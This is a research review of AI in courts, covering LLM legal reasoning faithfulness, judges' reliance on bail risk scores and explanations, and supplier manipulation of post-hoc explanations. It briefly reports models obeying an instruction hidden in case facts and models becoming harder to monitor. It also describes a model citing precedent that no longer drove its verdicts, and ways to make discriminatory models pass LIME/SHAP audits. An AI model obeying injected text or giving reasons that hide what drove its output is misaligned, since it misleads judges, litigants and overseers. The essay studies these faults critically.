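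The models are also small. Six of the seven have between 8 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the systems a court would probably buy now. The seventh, Llama-3.3-70B, changed its verdict in 76.7 per cent of the Supreme Court cases, the highest rate in the audit, but in only 40.0 per cent of the human rights cases. A model built for legal reasoning, which the researchers could reproduce only approximately, did no better overall than the general ones. It would be rash to apply any of these percentages to a frontier model. (The audit also found that models mostly obeyed an instruction hidden in the case facts, which is a question of manipulation.)

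The method may be more useful to courts than the numbers, because anyone who can run the model can apply it to a single case. In the bail case, the defendant's lawyer could submit the same facts with an invented statute that forbids detaining anyone for a non-violent misdemeanour. If the model still recommended detention, she would have good evidence that the real statute had not produced the first recommendation. She could also lower the score from 60 to 20 and change nothing else. If the recommendation changed to release, the score had influenced it, even if the draft reasons never mentioned the score.

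### Sound reasons and correct predictions

Swapping authorities tests what influenced a verdict, but not whether the reasoning is legally sound, which matters just as much to a judge who might adopt it. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, using GPT-5.4 and 30 recent European Court of Human Rights cases on freedom of expression. Under Article 10, the Court asks whether the state interfered with expression and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society.

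The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the facts and the national law and asked for an assessment and a prediction. One prompt let the model choose its method, another gave it the four steps as written by a legal expert, and the third asked it to derive the steps from the Court's official guide. Three senior law students compared assessments from 22 of the cases with the Court's reasoning and scored each step out of five for comprehensiveness.

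| Prompt | Comprehensiveness (out of 5) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No method given | 3.95 | 82% |
| Expert's four steps | 4.45 | 77% |
| Court's guide | 4.22 | 77% |
| Always predicting a violation | none | 77% |

The expert's prompt produced the best reasoning, but its predictions were no better than those of a rule that ignores the case. The plain prompt beat that rule by one case. Across all scored assessments, the correlation between comprehensiveness and a correct prediction was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Assessments with correct predictions scored 4.27 on average, compared with 4.20 for those with wrong predictions.

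Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor stand-in for the quality of reasoning. They are probably right, but this sample could not have shown much of a relationship between the two even if one existed, because most scores were 4 or 5 and each prompt produced only four or five wrong predictions. The model also never saw the parties' submissions, so some of its wrong predictions may have been reasonable given the information it had. The study better supports a narrower warning that a court should not trust a prediction more because the reasons given for it are thorough.

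In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, which concerned printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners, GPT-5.4 with the expert's prompt wrote that its analysis "strongly supports" finding the interference unlawful. Under Article 10, that finding would settle the case in the applicant's favour, but the model went on to the remaining steps as though the question were still open. The Court held that the interference was lawful, which the parties had not disputed. It also held that the interference was proportionate because prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of photocopies, a practical point that GPT-5.4 missed.

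A judge who reads carefully can catch a fault like the one about lawfulness, because the conclusion of one step plainly has no effect on what follows. The model never cited a paragraph of the facts that did not exist, but it cited about 21 paragraphs per case, compared with the Court's average of about 13, so a reader has a lot to check and little indication of which facts mattered.

The visible assessment is also only part of what GPT-5.4 writes. Before answering, it produces internal reasoning that OpenAI charges for but does not release. This hidden text averaged between about 1,700 and 3,550 tokens (fragments of text) per case, compared with about 960 to 1,340 for the visible assessments. OpenAI may return a short summary of it, but with the plain prompt the summary was empty half the time. Raina and colleagues compare the hidden text to a court's private deliberations and chose not to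 assess it. The comparison works if the visible assessment is a justification for the judge to accept or reject. It works less well if the court needs to know what produced the output, because the most relevant text is then the part the supplier withholds. Even the hidden text may become less informative, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

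### Judges' reasons leave things out too

Human judges also write reasons that omit what influenced them. This is partly why some scholars think courts don't need a causal account of an AI's decisions. A controlled experiment from 2016 gives some idea of how large the problem is. Spamann and Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and whether a precedent supported upholding or reversing his conviction. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o the same case 25 times in each of the four combinations.

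The defendant's character had a statistically significant effect on the judges' decisions, but the precedent did not. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. GPT-4o followed the precedent, and sympathy had no significant effect on its decisions. When the precedent supported the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while the judges upheld it about 40 per cent of the time.

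Three of the judges voted to reverse the conviction but wrote reasons for upholding it, a mistake GPT-4o never made. These were probably slips, since the judges had only an hour to decide, and Spamann and Klöhn corrected the votes in the data. The omission of sympathy from the written reasons is more troubling, because those reasons matched the votes and no reader could have found anything wrong with them.

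On this evidence GPT-4o's reasons look more faithful than the judges'. They cited precedent 99 per cent of the time, and precedent did affect the verdicts. Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account because real judges often do. Sympathy still had no significant effect, but the effect of precedent disappeared, even though GPT-4o went on citing precedent in 89 per cent of its reasons. This closely resembles the result of the authority swap, in a more realistic case and with a better model. A judge who read those citations would have had no hint that anything had changed, although precedent may still have had an effect too small for 100 runs to detect.

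Two further results suggest that GPT-4o's reasons adapted to its verdict. Posner and Saran told it to decide the case under each of five judicial philosophies, including formalism and realism, and it upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction each time. As a realist, it justified this by citing the realities of modern warfare and the need to hold people accountable. A real judge might do this too, since different philosophies can support the same verdict. The researchers also asked for verdicts without reasons and got much the same pattern, so writing the reasons had apparently contributed little to reaching the verdicts.

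In another version, GPT-4o evaluated the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of as a judge. Whether the defendant was sympathetic now had a significant effect, although it was irrelevant, and the model's reasons did not mention it. The model agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, whereas the judges had favoured him.

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with models newer than GPT-4o, including Gemini 3 Pro, and most of them also followed precedent. Sympathy influenced Llama 4 Scout in the same direction as it did the judges. The researchers suspect that the newer models detected cues that GPT-4o had missed because it worked from summaries of the longest documents.

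One advantage of an AI model over a human judge is that the influence of sympathy is easier to check in a single case. A litigant with access to the model could rerun her own case without the sympathetic facts. It took 31 judges to reveal the same influence, and the result does not show which of them were swayed.

Another possible remedy is to make the model commit to its reasons before it decides. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried this with language models that graded summaries of documents. When the models saw misleading labels for who or what had written each summary, their grades and explanations shifted to fit the labels. The labels had markedly less effect when a model first had to write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, and then score the summaries from those notes alone, without editing them. A court tool could similarly require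 the model to make a finding on each statutory condition before it recommends an outcome. However, grading summaries is a much simpler task than deciding a case, and a model that already favours detention might choose its findings to match.

### Reading the model's internals

If a model's written reasoning is unreliable, a court might want to examine its internal calculations directly, and researchers can now do some of this for open-weight models. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) searched the internal states of three small models for the 26 trade secrets factors used by CATO, a program for teaching case-based argument. They generated thousands of short passages, each containing a factor such as "the claimant took no security measures", and recorded each model's internal state as a set of numbers while it processed them. They then trained a simple classifier,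 called a probe, to detect from those numbers whether a factor was present.

The probes were almost perfect, with AUCs of at least 0.998 for every factor in every model. But a program that only counted words and word pairs was nearly perfect too. The passages were so clearly worded that a probe could have succeeded by detecting vocabulary, even if the model represented nothing a lawyer would recognise as a legal factor. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge this and suggest new passages that change the legally relevant facts while keeping the wording similar.

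They also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of thousands of candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. A single well-chosen feature identified a factor with an average AUC of about 0.95. In the smallest model, the best feature for "the information could be reverse-engineered" was also the best for "the defendant actually reverse-engineered it". These are different facts in law, since a defendant may steal a secret that could have been reverse-engineered. The shared feature does not prove that the model confuses them, because other features may keep them apart, but an engineer can use it to decide which pairs of cases to test, and written reasoning would be unlikely to provide that kind of lead.

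A probe shows that information is present in the model, not that the model uses it. To find out what it uses, researchers have to interfere with the calculation. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, did this with individual neurons, the small units whose outputs make up a model's internal state. They scored each neuron *i* by

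$$A_i = h_i \times \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

where *h<sub>i</sub>* is the neuron's output and the fraction is how much the probability of the target answer *y* to question *x* would change if that output changed slightly. The score estimates how far the probability would fall without the neuron. The researchers averaged it over many questions and switched off the top 0.5 per cent of neurons.

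Switching off the influential neurons cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on CaseHOLD from 67.8 to 0.2 per cent, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 65.0 per cent. The three legal tests, from China, the United States and Switzerland, shared relatively many influential neurons, which suggests that some of the mechanisms the models use for law carry over between legal systems.

In both Qwen models, switching off the neurons for one task also ruined performance on nearly all the others, including mathematics and translation, so many of those neurons probably do something general, such as producing an answer in the required form. Onami and colleagues got more specific effects after excluding the neurons that all the tasks shared. Some of the scores also look unstable. On the Swiss exam questions, switching off random neurons *raised* Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 14.2 to 43.6 per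 cent, which is hard to explain if the test measures legal ability. Even without these problems, the results would show only that the model needs certain neurons to answer legal questions, not whether a litigant's missing security measures decided her case.

To do that, researchers would have to combine the two methods. They would find the internal signal for a factor, suppress it while the model decides a case, and see whether the verdict changes. If the written reasons relied on the factor but the verdict stayed the same without it, the reasons would be suspect. Zhang and Ashley propose experiments of this kind, and Sadhu and colleagues suggest altering a model's internal representation of the authority partway through its reasoning. Both experiments require access to the model's parameters, so a court that uses a closed commercial model would have to ask the supplier to run the experiments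 and report the results.

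## Do explanations help judges and litigants make better decisions?

Even if a supplier ran those experiments and found an explanation faithful, the explanation would help a court only if people made better decisions with it. People can understand a system better, or follow it more often, without making better decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Martens and colleagues, who had a language model rewrite Shapley-style attributions as short stories. Readers understood the model's reasoning much better, but they agreed with its predictions as often as before.

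Suppose the software in the bail case suggests release or detention for 100 defendants and is right about 70. The table shows how one judge might respond if the software gives no explanation, a convincing explanation, or one that is easy to check.

| | Correct suggestions followed (of 70) | Wrong suggestions followed (of 30) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 20 | 70 |
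| Convincing explanation | 65 | 25 | 70 |
| Checkable explanation | 60 | 10 | 80 |

The convincing explanation leads the judge to follow 90 suggestions instead of 80, but she makes just as many mistakes. With the checkable explanation, she follows only 70 suggestions and gets 80 cases right.

Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong. This judge follows 67 per cent of the wrong suggestions with no explanation, 83 per cent with the convincing explanation and 33 per cent with the checkable one. Recovery from error means rejecting a wrong output and reaching the right answer. Her recovery rates are 33 per cent with no explanation, 17 per cent with the convincing one and 67 per cent with the checkable one. The two rates add up to 100 per cent in each case only because she has two options. In a test with five possible answers, someone can reject the system's wrong answer and choose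 another wrong one.

A person's accuracy with the system is

$$a\,g + (1-a)\,r$$

where *a* is the share of the system's outputs that are right, *g* is the share of those right outputs that the person follows, and *r* is the recovery rate. The person does better than the system alone only by correcting more of its errors than the number of its right answers she throws away.

### Judges with a score but no explanation

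The best evidence about real judges comes from a trial of the PSA, the points-based bail tool, in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the original analysis, calls it apparently the first randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The judge received the PSA scores and a recommendation in randomly selected cases, then either required cash bail or accepted a signature bond, which lets a defendant go without paying.

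Judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation 75.5 per cent of the time when they saw it and 70 per cent of the time when they did not, a net increase of about one decision in 18. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review mistakenly gives 70 per cent as the rate for judges who received the recommendations.

Ben-Michael and colleagues report counts showing that the recommendations influenced the judge in both directions. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43 per cent of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52 per cent after seeing it. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15 per cent of cases without seeing the recommendation and 11 per cent after seeing it. Overall, the judge imposed cash bail on about a quarter of defendants, with or without the recommendation.

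The researchers counted cash bail as correct if the defendant would otherwise have missed a hearing or committed a new offence, but nobody can observe what a defendant would have done under a decision the judge did not make. Random assignment made the groups with and without scores alike, so the researchers could estimate the difference in errors between them without knowing the total number in either. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, and ten of those released on a signature bond commit a new offence in the group without scores, compared with eight in the group with them. About the same number in each group would have offended if everyone had been released, so the judge with the scores must have required bail from about two more of those people.

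The trial showed no significant difference in the overall error rate, in unnecessary bail or in missed risks. These were interim data, and with fewer than 1,000 cases in each group, the trial could have missed an improvement of a few percentage points. The judge may also have been right to resist the PSA, because following it automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed alone.

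*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests in a larger trial in four Utah counties, which found a bigger effect on decisions. Judges decided from paperwork, without a hearing, and were much harsher than the PSA recommended. When it recommended release without cash bail, judges agreed in about 20 per cent of cases if they had not seen the recommendation and 28 per cent if they had (calculated from the paper's counts). With about 5,000 cases in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps the recommendation had more influence because the judges had little other information.

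The Utah report also listed the nine facts behind the scores and the events in the defendant's record that those facts came from. Judges who received the report may have been responding to that list rather than to the scores, and the trial cannot separate the two effects.

Releasing more defendants does not necessarily mean making better decisions, and Imai and colleagues question how the quality of these decisions is usually judged. A risk score predicts what a defendant will do without bail, but bail prevents a crime only if it changes what he does. Under the definition used in Wisconsin, bail counts as correct even for a defendant who would be arrested with or without it.

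### What the wider research finds

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. In one laboratory experiment, people who saw an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in 7 per cent of cases. In another, the advice made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration when courts used a risk tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this reduction small, although it would lower a rate of 50 per cent to about 39. The risk of bias, which was serious in more than half of the studies, is a better reason for caution.

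These results are disappointing because it seems that good predictions could help a lot. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated bail decisions made by a machine-learning model and estimated that it could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent or incarceration by up to 41.9 per cent. The PSA is a different, simpler tool, but a model that does well in a simulation may still achieve little if judges receive its output only as advice.

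Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also find no sign of over-reliance, because judges often override the tools, and in Virginia the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time. These findings are evidence against blind obedience, but an override rate does not measure over-reliance because it does not show which recommendations were wrong. In the table above, the judge who receives no explanation rejects a fifth of the suggestions but still follows two-thirds of the wrong ones.

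One study in the review, by Angelova and colleagues, compared the decisions of 62 bail judges with an algorithm's recommendations and found that some of the judges did better than the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release defendants who had aggravating circumstances or were charged with violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people with out-of-state addresses, although an address only weakly predicted misconduct. The sample is small, but the finding suggests that judges add value by knowing which facts outside the algorithm's score matter.

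### Judges with an explanation

Few researchers have given explanations to judges. For *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), Yacoby, Green and colleagues interviewed eight sitting American judges who already used the PSA. Each judge read about invented defendants, saw the PSA's recommendation and made a decision while thinking aloud. The researchers then asked whether the judge wanted to reconsider after seeing counterfactual explanations, which listed single changes to the defendant's record that would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient.

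At first, the judges mistook the hypothetical changes for facts. One saw a counterfactual with a pending charge and wanted to know what the charge was. Others could not see how the same defendant's record had become both better and worse. In a real case, a judge who made this mistake might detain someone for a conviction that does not exist.

The researchers added a live tutorial for the last four judges, and nearly all of them could then explain correctly what a counterfactual was. But the tutorial made little difference, because once judges understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them. One judge asked the question that became the paper's title.

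Yacoby and colleagues think the judges' legal training explains this. Lawyers test causation by asking what would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, whereas a defendant with a different past seems irrelevant to the person in court. One judge did see a use for considering a different past at a hearing with lawyers present. If she heard that a defendant had turned his life around since missing a hearing long ago, she could look up what the PSA would recommend without that missed hearing.

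Her example suggests that a counterfactual is most useful when someone disputes the fact in question. In the bail case, the judge learns little from "Without the missed hearing, the score would be 38" if everyone agrees that the defendant missed it. But if his lawyer argues that the entry is a clerical error, the judge can see from the same sentence how correcting it would change the score.

The study cannot show that counterfactuals never help judges, because the judges completed only 4.4 cases each on average, had announced a decision before they saw the explanation, and worked on cases with no right answers. The interviews also revealed that one judge thought the PSA had made a mistake because a defendant of 20 or younger with no record scored 2 for new criminal activity instead of 1. The likely reason was the defendant's age, and a note explaining this might have cleared up the misunderstanding.

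*Artificial intelligence and renegotiation of commercial lease contracts affected by pandemic-related contingencies* (2022) reports an Italian survey in which judges, lawyers and other people with legal backgrounds saw a model's prediction about a lease dispute, followed by a feature attribution. The judges became markedly more confident in the prediction, while some of the other groups hardly changed. The paper treats this as a success, but greater confidence is good only if the prediction is right. An explanation that raised confidence in right and wrong predictions equally would have produced the same result.

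### Experiments that vary the explanation

Researchers have run more rigorous experiments on students and online volunteers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues gave 80 science and engineering students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Every student saw ChatGPT-5's answer to each question, and the researchers chose the questions so that six of the ten answers were right. Four groups of 20 students got different kinds of help with the answers (all figures in per cent).

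| What students saw | Right answers followed | Recovery from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

The model alone scored 60 per cent, and students who saw only its answers scored lower. Those who also saw its explanations were the only group to score higher than the model. They followed more of its right answers and caught more of its mistakes, which is what a court would want from an explanation, but they still failed to correct more than half of its wrong answers.

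The differences in accuracy are large for such small groups. The study had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the students would have done better on their own. The paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, so one of them is probably a copying error. LSAT questions test logic rather than legal knowledge, and each question includes all the information needed to answer it.

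The same researchers got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. They asked 27 students to answer alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent with the AI's answer and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Confidence did not rise until the students saw the explanation. In a separate experiment with 100 students, those who saw a language model's explanation recovered from 16.2 per cent of wrong answers. This was the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups could have been due to chance.

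Marusich and colleagues used a task more like risk scoring. They recruited 320 people online to predict, from a short table of facts, whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a pupil would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. Some also saw an explanation, which was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People relied on the AI more when they saw an explanation, but the increase was statistically significant only for the neutral one. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from cases where GPT-4o was wrong, as with the convincing explanation in the bail example. The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to produce more reliance, but the extremely persuasive text seems to have put some readers off. A court therefore cannot count on preventing over-reliance by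 banning persuasive language, because plain, fluent reasons may be enough to cause it.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online participants to assess eight factual claims with help from an AI system that judged half of them correctly. Participants could check each verdict by opening, on the same page, the two documents the system had relied on. Some got an explanation of the verdict, some got an explanation of why the system was uncertain, and the rest got only the verdict and a percentage for the system's certainty. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

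Participants used the system's verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference. They said they had used the documents in 68 per cent of their decisions, more than any other source, and only three people never opened a document. But the explanations did affect how much people read. Without one, 83 per cent of participants opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 per cent with one.

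This need not be bad, since a good summary saves time. In this experiment, participants who read less did not follow wrong verdicts significantly more often. But caution was probably easier in the experiment than it is in court, because participants could always choose "Do more research" without penalty, whereas a judge who wants more information about a defendant may have to keep him in jail while she waits for it.

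### Is it worth checking?

These results make more sense if we think about when it is worth a reader's time to check an explanation. In a simple model, a reader checks if

$$c < p \times d \times L$$

where *c* is the cost of checking, *p* is how likely the reader thinks an error is, *d* is the chance that checking would reveal it, and *L* is how much avoiding the error is worth to the reader.

Suppose the judge in the bail case thinks one in 20 records of missed hearings is wrong. Checking the court file would reveal nine in ten of these mistakes, and she would spend up to an hour to avoid an error. Checking is then worth 0.05 × 0.9 × 60 = 2.7 minutes of her time, so she will open the file if it is a click away but not if she has to send for it. If a fluent explanation convinces her that only one record in 100 is wrong, checking is worth about half a minute and she probably won't do it.

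An explanation can therefore help by making errors easier to find, or do harm by making them seem unlikely. In the LSAT experiment, students could check each step of the argument against the question. Checking was harder with the visual puzzles because they had to translate sentences into shapes. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, checking could reveal almost nothing, because a reader who sees that a pupil studies for five hours a week still can't tell whether he will pass.

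The documents in the fact-checking experiment were easy to open, and most people opened them. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked on links to outside sources. They also found that participants with more trust in the system used its explanations more and the documents less, as the model would predict for readers who think an error is unlikely.

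The model does not explain everything. The expert-written explanations in the LSAT experiment should have been about as easy to check as ChatGPT-5's, but they were much less helpful. The two experiments by Cohen and colleagues also used different AI models, so the type of puzzle may not be the only reason their results differed. And people sometimes skip even easy checks. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) describes how a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in July 2025 because it contained fabricated quotations, which anyone could have caught by looking up the cases. Gultekin-Várkonyi argues that fluent text encourages lawyers to defer to it, which is plausible, but the article offers no experiment to support this.

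In the bail case, the judge could easily check the recorded facts behind the score if the explainer linked each one to the court file. The defendant can check them even more easily because he already knows whether he missed the hearing, and correcting that error may spare him months in jail. This is a practical reason to give him the explanation even if the judge has read it. He can't do much about a wrong weight in the model, though, unless his lawyer can afford an expert.

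### What a trial in court would measure

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned explanations to judges deciding real cases, and experiments with litigants are even harder to find. The existing studies tested real judges without varying the explanation, tested explanations on people who were not judges, or asked a few judges about invented cases.

A good trial would compare at least three groups: one with the score alone, one with the score and an explanation, and one with the score and direct links to the records behind it. The links would show whether any benefit came from the explanation or just from easier access to the evidence. Researchers could measure:

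- **Understanding:** whether the judge or lawyer can predict how the score would change if a particular fact were different.
- **Reliance:** how often judges follow the system, counted separately for right and wrong outputs.
- **Recovery:** how many of the system's errors judges correct, and how long this takes them.
- **Challenges:** how many mistakes the defence finds, how many it raises in court, and how often it succeeds.

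Researchers must know which outputs are wrong to measure recovery. In a simulation, they can plant errors, such as another person's conviction or an overruled precedent, and see who notices. They cannot ethically do this in real cases, so a full study would need both a simulation and a field trial like the one in Wisconsin. For questions of law, a panel of experienced judges could decide in advance which answers are acceptable.

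The trial would also have to be large. Even if every case had a known right answer, researchers would need about 3,500 cases in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 30 to 27 per cent. A bail trial would need more, because nobody can observe what every defendant would have done if released. Judges who see explanations in some cases may apply what they learn to their other cases, which would make the explanations look less useful than they are. Researchers could avoid this by assigning whole courts to each group, but they would then need to recruit many courts.

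## Can the supplier of a system manipulate its explanations?

Unlike the researchers who ran these experiments, a supplier gains when people accept its system's output. If a defendant's lawyer shows that a risk score relies on something it shouldn't, the supplier may lose the court's business and face the same challenge elsewhere. Yet the supplier usually provides the explanation the lawyer must work from.

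Bordt and colleagues argue against post-hoc explanations because the person who asks for one and the supplier who gives it can have opposing interests. A person who asks why a bank refused her a loan, or why software recommended jail, often wants to use the answer against whoever gives it, and it helps her only if it is true. But in their view, a complicated model has no single true reason for its output. Many short explanations are equally defensible, so the supplier can, without saying anything false, pick one that is hard to contest.

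They contrast this with how people come to trust a human expert. An expert who will have to answer more questions later has a reason to be truthful now, because she would lose that trust if she gave a bad explanation. The defendant in the bail case gets one explanation, which he cannot test, from a company he may never deal with again.

*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) raises a similar worry from legal theory. It argues that explanations of AI outputs serve only one of the purposes of legal reasons well, that of strengthening the decision-maker's authority. Requiring a machine to justify its outputs does not make it deliberate more carefully. The argument is weaker for decision support, where a judge still has to give reasons, but it suggests why a convincing explanation can benefit a supplier even if it is uninformative.

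Even if "Why did he score 60?" has no single true answer, "What would he have scored without the missed hearing?" has exactly one, and anyone who can run the model can find it. The risk of manipulation therefore arises when the supplier chooses which question to answer.

### Four choices

Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that affect an explanation: the method, its parameters, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary and the reference population.

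To show how the choice of method affects an explanation, Bordt and colleagues built a model that uses 12 facts from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. It was right 87 per cent of the time. They explained its prediction for one person with two versions of SHAP, which computes Shapley shares, as well as with LIME and with DiCE, which is based on counterfactuals. The four attributions differed markedly. One version of SHAP gave a large share to the person's age, while DiCE gave the largest share to capital gains. Bordt and colleagues agree that these methods measure different things, but point out that the supplier gets to choose which of those things to measure.

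Different counterfactual methods can also give different explanations for the same decision. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) lists the results of nine methods for one person whom a model had refused credit. One method found no explanation. Another changed only the entry for the applicant's bank account, another changed only the entry for other investments, and another changed all 14 recorded facts, including the applicant's sex. A single method can also produce many explanations to choose from. On a German credit dataset with 20 facts per person, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each individual.

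Parameters can change a counterfactual program's explanations, just as changing one setting moved LIME's shares for the bail defendant from 20 and 30 to about 23 and 33. Some counterfactual programs also let the user list which facts an explanation may mention. If the list omits sex, no explanation will show that sex made a difference. Other programs use random numbers, so a supplier who dislikes one explanation can run the program again.

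The decision boundary separates the cases that get one result from those that get the other. Many models can fit the same data about equally well but treat unusual cases differently, and those differences affect the explanations. Suppose the supplier replaces the original two-input bail model with one that gives a higher score to people with prior arrests only.

| | Original model | Alternative model |
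|---|---|---|
| Score with neither fact | 10 | 10 |
| Score with prior arrests only | 20 | 35 |
| Score with missed hearings only | 30 | 30 |
| Score with both | 60 | 60 |
| Shapley share for arrests | 20 | 27.5 |
| Shapley share for missed hearings | 30 | 22.5 |

With a threshold of 40, both models suggest detention only for people with both arrests and missed hearings, so their suggestions are equally accurate. But missed hearings are the main factor in the original model's explanation, and arrests are the main factor in the alternative's.

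Bordt and colleagues found something similar with real data when they fitted two types of model to the records of diabetes patients. The models' predictions matched 94 per cent of the time, but their explanations could be quite different even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. *X Hacking* (2024) used ordinary software that automatically searches for accurate models. On several familiar datasets, the software found models that were more accurate than the starting model, but in which a particular fact was no longer among the three most important. A supplier could choose such a model and truthfully say that it had picked a more accurate one.

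### Compared with whom?

The reference population is perhaps the easiest choice to overlook, because an explanation may omit it. In the original two-input model, the defendant, who has prior arrests and missed hearings, scores 60. His Shapley shares depend on the people the explainer compares him with.

| Reference population | Their score | Share for arrests | Share for missed hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
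| People with neither fact | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| People with prior arrests but no missed hearings | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| People with missed hearings but no prior arrests | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Every row is correct. Arrests contribute nothing in the second row because the defendant doesn't differ from those people in that respect, so the missed hearings account for the whole difference between 20 and 60.

Suppose his lawyer argues that the arrests mostly reflect where the police patrol. The supplier could reply that arrests contributed 0 points to his score, and defend the comparison by saying that a defendant should be compared with other people who have records. A reference population split evenly between the first two groups would attribute 10 points to arrests, and other mixtures could give any figure between 0 and 20. But deleting the arrests from his file would cut his score from 60 to 30, whichever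 population the supplier chose.

Bordt and colleagues constructed an example with two groups of credit applicants, such as men and women. Nearly all of the attribution went to one fact about an applicant when they compared her only with her own group, and to a different fact when they compared her with everyone. Neither comparison is obviously wrong, since a lender might reasonably want to know how she differs from other women or from applicants in general.

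### Why selection is hard to detect

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender, Bob, whose model refuses Alice a loan. Bob tells her she would have got it if she had earned 10,000 euros more and worked for two more years. Alice gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds. She never learns that the model would also have accepted her the first time if she had been a man. Bob had said he preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so by his own rule he should have given her this one, which changes only her sex.

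*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* distinguishes recourse, where a person accepts a decision as correct and wants a better one next time, from contestation, where she thinks the decision was wrong. The explanation Alice received gave her good advice for recourse, but it probably made her less likely to contest a discriminatory decision.

Hinns and colleagues count an explanation as cherry-picked if it is not the best available by the provider's true criterion. They tested whether an auditor could catch a provider who secretly avoided counterfactuals that mentioned sex, marital status or family relationship. The auditor had the model, the code and the provider's stated rule, which was to choose the explanation with the fewest changes. The auditor found nothing wrong after checking ten people, but after checking 100 found eight whose explanations were worse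 than the rule should have produced. When the provider instead claimed to choose the counterfactual closest to the person on a numerical scale, checking the first ten people was enough to expose the manipulation. Many counterfactuals tie for the fewest changes, so a provider can choose among them by a hidden preference without breaking the stated rule.

Auditors with less information do worse. Hinns and colleagues compared explanations that could mention any fact with explanations barred from mentioning the sensitive ones, in 100 pairs of runs on the same 500 people. Random variation was large enough to hide the censorship. In 25 of the pairs, the censored explanations needed fewer changes on average than the uncensored ones, so they looked better by that measure.

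*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that defendants who pool their explanations to catch a supplier can need an enormous number of cases. An explanation like LIME's implies that the model follows a simple rule for people similar to the defendant. To check that, an auditor needs the model's outputs for several such people. If "similar" means sharing the defendant's answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and each question independently splits the population in half, only one person in 1,024 qualifies. With 20 questions, it is about one in a million. The proof does not cover Shapley shares, which have no definite region of similar people, but nothing suggests that they are easier to audit this way.

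Suppliers can also design a discriminatory model so that the explanation methods LIME and SHAP make it look fair, according to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The survey describes a proof that suppliers can misrepresent a model's fairness even when its predictions are public, provided the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and does not inspect the model itself.

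### Fixing the explanation in advance

One reply to Bordt and colleagues is to take these choices away from the supplier. Before a court starts using a system, the contract could specify the explanation method, the parameters, the reference population and the rule for choosing among counterfactuals. Hinns and colleagues recommend setting this kind of standard over trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. They would also fix the random numbers in advance, or combine the results of many runs.

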